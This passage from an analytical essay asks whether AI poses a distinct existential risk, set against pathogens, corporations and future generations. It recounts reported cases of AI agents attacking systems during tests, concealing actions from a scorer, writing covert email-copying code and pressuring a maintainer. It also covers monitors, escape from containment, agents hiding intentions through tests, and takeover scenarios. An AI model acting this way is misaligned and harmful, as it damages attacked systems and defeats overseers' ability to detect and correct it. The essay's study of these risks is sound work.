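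Impossible tasks also played a large part in OpenAI's case. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Giving an agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish a task is much easier than controlling a superintelligence.

OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack computer systems during the same test. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system, which uses AI to read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

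The incident also provided some evidence that developers can influence what AI systems want. Some agents read the messages about the attack, judged it wrong and refused to join. The same agency that allows an AI system to resist control also allows it to cooperate, whereas a bacterium cannot choose not to infect a patient.

A hundredfold improvement may still leave many failures. If agents attacked other systems in 10 per cent of runs, it would cut that to 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000 attacks in a million runs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their testing environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. This supports step (3) of the power argument, that control is not assured, but it doesn't show that an escape would be impossible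 to recover from.

People already manage human agents whose goals differ from their own. In Carlsmith's example, you can hire a contractor who wants money for himself if you pay him for his work, keep him away from your bank account and rely on the law to discourage theft. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes banks taking similar precautions with AI agents. They are limiting which systems the agents can reach and how long they can work, and preparing to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. By late November, no bank had suffered an incident in which a model bypassed its safeguards.

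In Carlsmith's example, keeping the contractor away from the account might not work if he were a much better hacker than you realised. The banks' measures are reasonable protection against today's agents, but their success wouldn't show that similar measures could contain a superintelligence.

More recent reports add to the evidence but don't change it much. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an agent that wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI, which disclosed the event on 18 November, suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over at least 80 alleged security incidents, according to the Russian edition of *Inc.*, a business magazine. OpenAI denies that it systematically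 neglected safety, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

After a series of computer failures in November, the US homeland security secretary said a contact had told him superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigators instead found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. The article also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Humanity could recover from even such a disaster.

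Hindustan Times also quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who thinks "significant loss of control events" are already happening. He is right if "loss of control" includes temporary losses. A United Nations scientific panel uses the term for any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. But an existential catastrophe would require an irreversible loss of control.

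### Opacity

AI developers often can't explain how their own systems work. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, turn this into an argument for existential risk:

1. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding the mechanisms involved.
2. Developers create AI systems by starting with a random system and repeatedly adjusting it toward the behaviour they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms that result.
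3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to do things that nobody wants.
4. If such systems are powerful, the results may be catastrophic.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expressed this worry in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), writing that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made" and that each larger system shows more signs of awareness of what it is.

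People have been growing things they don't understand for thousands of years. Brewers used yeast long before anyone knew it was alive. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, about a century before scientists discovered viruses. Grace and colleagues make the same objection to their own first step, noting that drug development seems to involve a lot of trial and error with little understanding of mechanisms. They also point out that the argument doesn't show how large the risk is. The argument's last step begins "if such systems are powerful", so it depends on the same undefined threshold as the power argument.

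Carlsmith thinks opacity could be an important difference between AI and technologies such as bridges and rockets, which engineers design part by part from known physical principles. But he accepts that nobody has settled how much of past technologies' safety came from understanding and how much from experiment, and he mentions biology as a possible exception.

Doctors often didn't know how treatments worked, so they ran trials. A trial can show that a drug is safe without showing why, because the drug doesn't act differently when doctors are watching. An AI system might act differently when watched, so not understanding a system is much more dangerous if the system can plan. By itself, developers' lack of understanding does little to distinguish AI from a nineteenth-century vaccine.

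In some ways AI is easier to study than living things. Developers can copy a model exactly, run it thousands of times and record every calculation it makes. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the reasoning the agents wrote, and viruses produce no such record. But Carlsmith doubts that even a complete account of the mechanism would be enough. A programmer may understand every line of a chess program and still be unable to predict its moves, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as it does. A planner more capable than its makers might be hard to predict for the same reason.

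### Could anyone hide from it?

Buterin's case for treating AI separately starts from the claim that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. In his essay "My techno-optimism", he argues that even the worst pandemics, nuclear wars or climate disasters would leave parts of civilisation intact to rebuild. A superintelligence that turned against humanity could pursue the survivors, and he thinks even a colony on Mars might not be safe.

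In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said the disagreement is mainly about whether AI belongs with past inventions like the printing press, which frightened people but turned out well, or with cases where a new species arrived and replaced a less capable one. In 2024 he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9 per cent, slightly below his earlier figure of 10 per cent.

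Buterin is right that an AI that pursued survivors would remove the main obstacle to extinction by disease. Islanders can outlast a virus by refusing visitors, but that wouldn't protect them from an AI that knew where they were and could send machines after them.

But a technology could reach remote places without pursuing anyone. Mirror bacteria might spread through soil and water until no refuge was left, and the wind would have carried Freitas's airborne replicators over the whole planet. If either is possible, AI is not the only technology that could leave no surviving islands of civilisation. A superintelligence would also need a motive to pursue survivors. A few thousand people on an island would be no threat to it if it controlled everywhere else, and it might ignore them unless it wanted their land or expected them to build a rival.

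If people survived but permanently lost power to AI, that would still be an existential catastrophe, which is why Carlsmith's fifth premise refers to losing power rather than dying. A defender can therefore drop the claim that AI would hunt down every survivor, but would then have to explain why no group of survivors could ever recover control.

### One attempt

Buterin is optimistic about most technology partly because people have often repaired the damage it caused, as they did with smog, acid rain and the ozone layer. Repair depends on surviving the first failure, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity wouldn't survive one with superintelligence. In their view, developers can test their methods only on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity, and those methods then have to work on the first system strong enough to do so.

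Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence would combine the difficulties of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. The makers of a space probe can test it for years, but they can't retrieve it for repairs after launch. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction can grow faster than operators can respond, and at Chernobyl the power surged out of control within seconds. In computer security, attackers search for the rare case that the designers overlooked, so a program that almost always works may still be unsafe.

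The comparisons with Mars probes and Chernobyl are good evidence that clever engineers fail at hard problems. But people could try again after those failures. NASA later sent other probes to Mars, and engineers modified reactors of the Chernobyl type. The claim that a failure with superintelligence would be final needs a separate argument about what the system could do to people and why they couldn't stop it.

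Even if AI does resist control, that doesn't set it apart from biotechnology. Carlsmith himself says that an escaped engineered virus is a better analogy for a misaligned AI system than a plane or a rocket, because the virus becomes harder to contain as it spreads. He writes that a laboratory storing a virus capable of killing nearly everyone should be able to withstand a nuclear attack. RAND similarly warned that mirror life might be impossible to contain once a viable organism existed.

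Reviewers mostly objected to the sharp division between weak systems and strong ones. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher William MacAskill both thought the argument depended heavily on AI making a sudden leap. If AI improves in smaller steps, developers will see many survivable failures and learn from each one how to control a slightly more capable system.

A defender can reply that even if AI improves in small steps, some system will be the first that could overcome human control. Earlier systems with bad goals might behave well because they had no chance of succeeding, and developers would then learn little about what a system would do once it could succeed. But this requires every version to hide its intentions through many tests, and the reviewers can reasonably doubt that all of them would manage it.

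The 2026 incidents give some support to both views. OpenAI and AISI caught agents misbehaving before the agents could do irreversible harm, and both changed their procedures, which is what the reviewers expect. Cotra is less hopeful. These agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they could easily have hidden if that had been their aim. Later agents might hide, so she isn't sure developers will get another warning as clear.

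### The features compared

In the table, "observed" means people have seen the feature, or its absence, in a real system. "Conjectured" means the entry depends on an inference about a system nobody has built or an event that hasn't happened.

| Technology | Strategic resistance | Opacity | Pursuit of survivors | No second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Observed: unauthorised action and concealment in tests. Conjectured: lasting resistance to shutdown | Observed: developers understand only part of how their systems work | Conjectured: requires control of machines and a motive | Observed: people recovered from the failures so far. Conjectured: they could not recover from a hostile superintelligence |
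| Engineered pathogens | Observed in natural pathogens: drug resistance evolves without a plan | Observed: biologists can't fully predict how a new pathogen will behave | Observed in natural pathogens: they spread but don't search. Conjectured: mirror bacteria reach refuges through soil and water | Observed: humanity recovered from every natural pandemic. Conjectured: it could not recover from mirror bacteria |
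| Nanotechnology replicators | Conjectured: none, because the proposed machines have no goals | Conjectured: low, because engineers would design each part | Conjectured: they spread on the wind but don't search | Conjectured: recovery depends on defences prepared in advance |
| Nuclear weapons | Observed: none in the weapons, though their owners plan and conceal | Observed: low, despite errors such as the 1954 miscalculation | Observed: people choose the targets | Observed: humanity recovered from their use in 1945. Conjectured: it might not recover from a full-scale war |

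The strongest reason to treat AI as different is that it may strategically resist control. This is also the only feature on which the 2026 incidents provide much new evidence. Opacity and the lack of a second attempt are partly shared with biology, but both are more serious in a system that can plan. Testing such a system is less useful, and its early failures are a less reliable guide to later ones.

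The AI behavior observed so far falls far short of the resistance to control that some people conjecture. One AI agent invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer. This was strategic, but it failed, and a person with the same aim could have done it. Corporations also pursue goals, conceal what they do and work around the rules, so anyone who defends the argument for existential risk by appealing to AI's agency has to explain why agency would be so much more dangerous in a machine.

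## Does an argument based on AI's goals prove too much about corporations and future generations?

A defender who relies on AI's agency can write it into the power argument as a new premise. For any technology T, the argument then runs:

1. If T becomes sufficiently powerful, it can end humanity.
2. T will probably become that powerful.
3. T is an agent whose goals may differ from ours, and control of it is not assured.
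4. So T is an existential risk.

Pathogens, self-copying machines, electricity and kites don't fit the new premise, because they have no goals. But companies and future generations do fit it, though nobody had them in mind when objecting to the original argument. Companies pursue profits that may come at other people's expense, and our great-grandchildren will probably want a world we would dislike.

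A company can be called a technology because people design it for a purpose, though the label may seem odd. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) called corporations artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. He thought people should worry about making corporations behave responsibly, and that the risk of robots taking over the world was very small.

### Grace's substitution

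Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) gives the fullest version of the objection about corporations. As Grace describes it, the basic case for existential risk from AI is that superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, that achieving those goals would probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that the systems will be able to take control of the future. She then repeats the case with corporations in place of AI systems.

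Most of the argument still makes sense when applied to corporations. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals society would choose, and a company that cares only about revenue might be useful for years before it had enough influence to do blatant harm. Large companies can also do things no individual could. Grace says that this reasoning points to real problems with corporations, but that people don't generally consider those problems existentially deadly.

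She expects defenders to answer that corporations are made of people who can restrain them, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough to destroy the world. She writes that the argument about AI must then include these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

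A defender could also accept the conclusion about corporations. One reader of Grace and Young's list thought it obvious that some corporations could be an existential risk if nobody kept them in check. But governments do keep corporations in check.

The post *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues, in reply to Grace, that she chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and apparently come close to using them several times. Some companies might also have kept nuclear arsenals if governments had let them. The post concludes that the record of human organisations could count for or against the argument about AI.

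This reply suggests a simpler explanation of why corporations seem safe. Perhaps they satisfy the premise about goals but have never become sufficiently powerful, so step (2) fails for them. When human organisations did acquire the means to destroy civilisation, many people came to regard them as an existential risk.

### Why corporations have stayed weaker than humanity

Defenders of the AI argument say that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else combined. A company with two million employees would be one of the largest in the world, but it would employ only one person in 4,000. It might still be dangerous if its employees all worked together perfectly, but they have their own aims and spend much of their time managing one another.

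Hiring more people also helps less when the work is hard to divide. Robert Miles's video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* explains why ("AGI" means artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human mental work). A company can design a better rocket than any single engineer because specialists can each work on a part, but strategy is harder to divide. Garry Kasparov once beat a crowd who chose their chess moves together over the internet. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* similarly suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

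Miles simulated a team in which everyone suggests an idea and the team uses the best one. He assumed that idea quality averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. On those assumptions, the best of 100 ideas scores about 150 on average and the best of 1,000 scores about 165, so ten times as many people improve the result by only 15 points. (Miles gives lower figures, about 125 and 135, which don't match his assumptions.)

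A real company would do worse, because colleagues tend to think of similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that a commentator thought was a mistake. Miles thinks a corporation playing Go would have rejected that move even if an employee had suggested it.

Corporations are also slow. Miles compares them to a computer disk sent through the post, which carries a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive. A company can do a lot of work in a month, but it can't react faster than the people in it, and he thinks this is a big part of why governments can control it.

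The people inside a corporation also limit what it will do. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that even tobacco companies consisted entirely of people, who might object to a plan that would kill them. An executive who had a competitor murdered would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to the company. Corporations also have to deal with rivals, governments and trading partners whose members think as quickly as their own.

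These are good explanations of why corporations haven't destroyed humanity, but they don't fully answer Grace. She asked for a reason that applies to corporations and not to AI, so each limit answers her only if AI systems would escape it.

### Would large numbers of AI systems have the same limits?

AI systems would probably not be limited to the speed at which people work. Software can already do many tasks much faster than people, though it still has to wait for factories and laboratories.

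Numbers alone would help AI systems less. In Miles's example, the best of a million ideas would score only about 197, and a million copies of one model would probably do worse because their ideas would be similar. To surpass people at strategy, the individual systems would have to be better at it. Arbital expects a superintelligence to do this by improving its own methods of thinking, which a company can't do to its employees' brains.

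Grace doubts that individual intelligence is what makes someone powerful. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to a society that has accumulated knowledge and learned to coordinate. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. So an AI system slightly cleverer than one person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society at designing weapons.

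This is a strong objection to inferring that AI will take over as soon as it outperforms the best individual. It sets a higher threshold, at which AI systems together outperform people together. Grace treats whether AI will reach that threshold as an empirical question about how much mental work AI does in total. AI systems probably couldn't take over the world if all of them combined were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity already knows.

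Coordination is harder to predict than speed. A reader of one of Carlsmith's essays pointed out that clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but don't think of themselves as a group and have conflicting interests. AI systems made by different companies for different customers might be just as divided. Copies of the same model would have more in common, but even in the Hugging Face attack, some agents refused to join.

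A few dissenters may not restrain a group very much. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the AI acted as a business consultancy. Each was based on a case in which an American regulator had accused a company of breaking the law, such as a bank that raised its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the AI wrote software. One program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

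On average, the teams met the business goal better than single agents did, but they were worse at following the ethical guidelines that Anthropic publishes for its models. In the main experiment, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused more tasks, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from a team also found a gap.

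Shen and colleagues think that agents working on a narrow part of a problem lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. When an agent refused to join a consultancy task, its colleagues stopped emailing it and carried on. So poor coordination made these teams less ethical, whereas defenders usually say it makes corporations safer.

The experiment doesn't show AI teams trying to gain power. The teams pursued goals that the researchers gave them, in situations designed to set profit against ethics. Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model would behave this way. If anything, the teams resembled badly run companies, and Grace could reasonably say that this strengthens her comparison, since people have long lived with such companies.

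### What happens when organisations stop needing people

The most important limit on corporations is that they need people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments also need people, and that this is largely why they serve human interests as well as they do. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of the country's income has gone to workers for over a century. Businesses therefore have to sell things that people want to buy, and people can afford them because businesses need their work. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

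Kulveit and colleagues think AI could end this dependence without any AI system seizing power. A company that replaced its staff with AI would outcompete one that didn't. As wages fell, people would have less to spend, and businesses would respond less to what they wanted. A government that taxed AI companies' profits would need its citizens' support less, and the companies could use their wealth to influence its policies. People might live comfortably for some time while losing influence over the future. In the worst case, AI systems would compete with people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities.

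Corporations depend on people who can restrain them, which considerably weakens the comparison with AI. Employees might refuse an order, executives fear prison, and customers can shop elsewhere. A company whose managers, workers and customers were AI systems would lose those restraints while keeping the same legal form and goal. We can't infer much about how such a company would behave from the good record of ordinary companies.

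The argument does depend on AI replacing people in almost every role. Workers' share of American income stayed about the same as electricity and computers spread, because people whose jobs disappeared found new ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could do the new jobs too. Their forecast is plausible for office work, but they don't put a probability on it.

Grace gives a reason to expect people to keep more control. AI systems don't need to be paid to work, and they may never have the right to own property or vote. Their earnings would then go to their human owners, which would put the AI systems at a severe disadvantage in gaining power gradually. But many people own very little, and owners who can't follow what their AI systems are doing may have legal control over them without actual control. Grace's point is better evidence that some people would keep their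 power than that humanity as a whole would.

### Hanson on future generations

In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson argued that our descendants will be "unaligned" with us even if nobody builds a dangerous AI system. He assumed that culture can change people's values enormously, that culture has changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy for the last 100,000 years, and that this rate will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If it does, a decade could bring as much change as five centuries would at today's pace. People alive now might then live to see a world run by far more powerful people with very different values.

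In some ways, our descendants fit the revised argument better than AI does. They will almost certainly be more powerful than we are, their goals will differ from ours, and we can't control people born after we die. Yet most people don't consider their descendants an existential risk.

Hanson accepted that this future differs in three ways from one in which a single AI system suddenly improves itself and takes over. Our descendants would come from biology and parenting instead of metal and mathematics. The change would be slower. A whole society would also be more likely than a single AI system to respect the property of people it no longer needed. He doubted that the difference in materials could matter much, and he thought the sudden takeover was implausible anyway.

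He also thought that if people had understood in advance what changes were coming, they would have voted against most of them. They turned against nuclear energy once they could picture a nuclear future, and later did something similar with the genetic engineering of humans. He warned that if they now stop AI because it makes the future look strange, they may stop the next big change too, and so on until progress ends.

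### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith answered Hanson in a 2024 essay by separating two fears about AI. One is that AI systems will kill people, overthrow governments or take property. The other is that they will fill the future with things that have no value. Hanson thinks people who worry about AI overestimate how different AI systems will be from us and underestimate how different future people will be. If he is right about both, being much more afraid of AI than of our descendants is a kind of prejudice.

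Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't done enough to show that AI systems will be like us. In a later Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson argues that companies will design AI systems to fit into jobs that people do now, and will test them for deception because the companies have to pay for any damage the systems cause. He also denies that kindness is the main thing that keeps people from robbing and killing one another. Working adults could in principle kill all the retired people and take their savings, but he thinks they refrain mainly because of the law, other people's disapproval, and the fear that they would be the victims of the next such revolution.

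Carlsmith replies that an AI system can do a human job well without having human values. He also thinks Hanson assumes that laws protecting people would still work if AI systems had most of the physical power. The second objection is hard to answer. Courts can deter a thief because the police are stronger than the thief. Workers also have parents and expect to be old one day, which gives them reasons to leave pensioners alone that AI systems might not have. Hanson could answer that AI systems would need laws to protect them from each other, and might not want to set a precedent by robbing people. But they could agree on rules that protected only AI systems, as human societies have often protected their own members and robbed outsiders.

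Carlsmith takes the other half of Hanson's argument more seriously. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates how far values have drifted, since ancient Greeks might approve of much of the modern world if they could think it over. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps somebody could have persuaded him otherwise. If Hanson is right, and our descendants will create a world that would seem worthless to us even after careful thought, Carlsmith points out that this would be a reason to try harder to influence their values. It wouldn't make a worthless future created by AI any better.

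Almost anyone is glad to have the values they ended up with, as even beings who loved suffering would be, so it doesn't help to say that we are glad the Greeks didn't make us more like them. But Carlsmith admits he is uncomfortable with controlling what future people care about, and he thinks people who want to control the values of AI systems should feel some of the same discomfort.

Hanson's argument therefore works against someone who counts any great change in values as an existential catastrophe. That person must either accept that ordinary cultural change is also an existential catastrophe or explain why a change is worse when AI causes it. Hanson's warning about progress also applies to them, because almost any important invention changes what people value.

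The comparison with future generations works less well against someone who fears that AI will kill everyone. New generations have always replaced old ones, but rarely by killing their parents. Hanson asks how sure we can be that this would continue if culture changed much faster, and nobody can be certain. But even people with very strange values would need breathable air, food and a tolerable climate, so they would have reason to keep the Earth habitable for humans. An AI system would need none of these, so the difference between metal and biology that Hanson dismissed matters here, whatever one thinks a metal mind is worth. And if a future generation did kill its elders, humanity would still exist afterwards.

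### The premise that survives

Corporations and future generations show that it isn't enough to say that AI systems are agents whose goals may differ from ours. The argument needs a narrower premise, that T will consist of agents that

- outperform humans collectively, and not just the best individuals
- don't depend on humans
- aren't constrained by values that humans share.

Corporations and governments don't fit this premise, because they depend on and consist of people. Our descendants will outperform us and won't need us once they grow up, so only the condition about values separates them from a hostile superintelligence. To answer Hanson, a defender therefore has to show that AI systems' values could differ from ours more dangerously than our descendants' values will.

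Grace gives a reason to doubt this. AI systems that learn to draw faces from examples get them almost exactly right, and hardly ever leave out a nose. If they learn human values equally well, the remaining errors might be no bigger than the differences between people's values. A reader replied that checking a face is much easier than checking whether an AI system has understood human values. People can also act against their own values, so an AI system that learns from their behaviour may copy their mistakes.

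Today's AI systems don't meet the condition about dependence. People build their chips, repair their data centres and run the power stations, so an AI system that killed everyone now would soon stop working. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to remove that protection one job at a time, because each company that replaces workers with AI will gain an advantage over its competitors.
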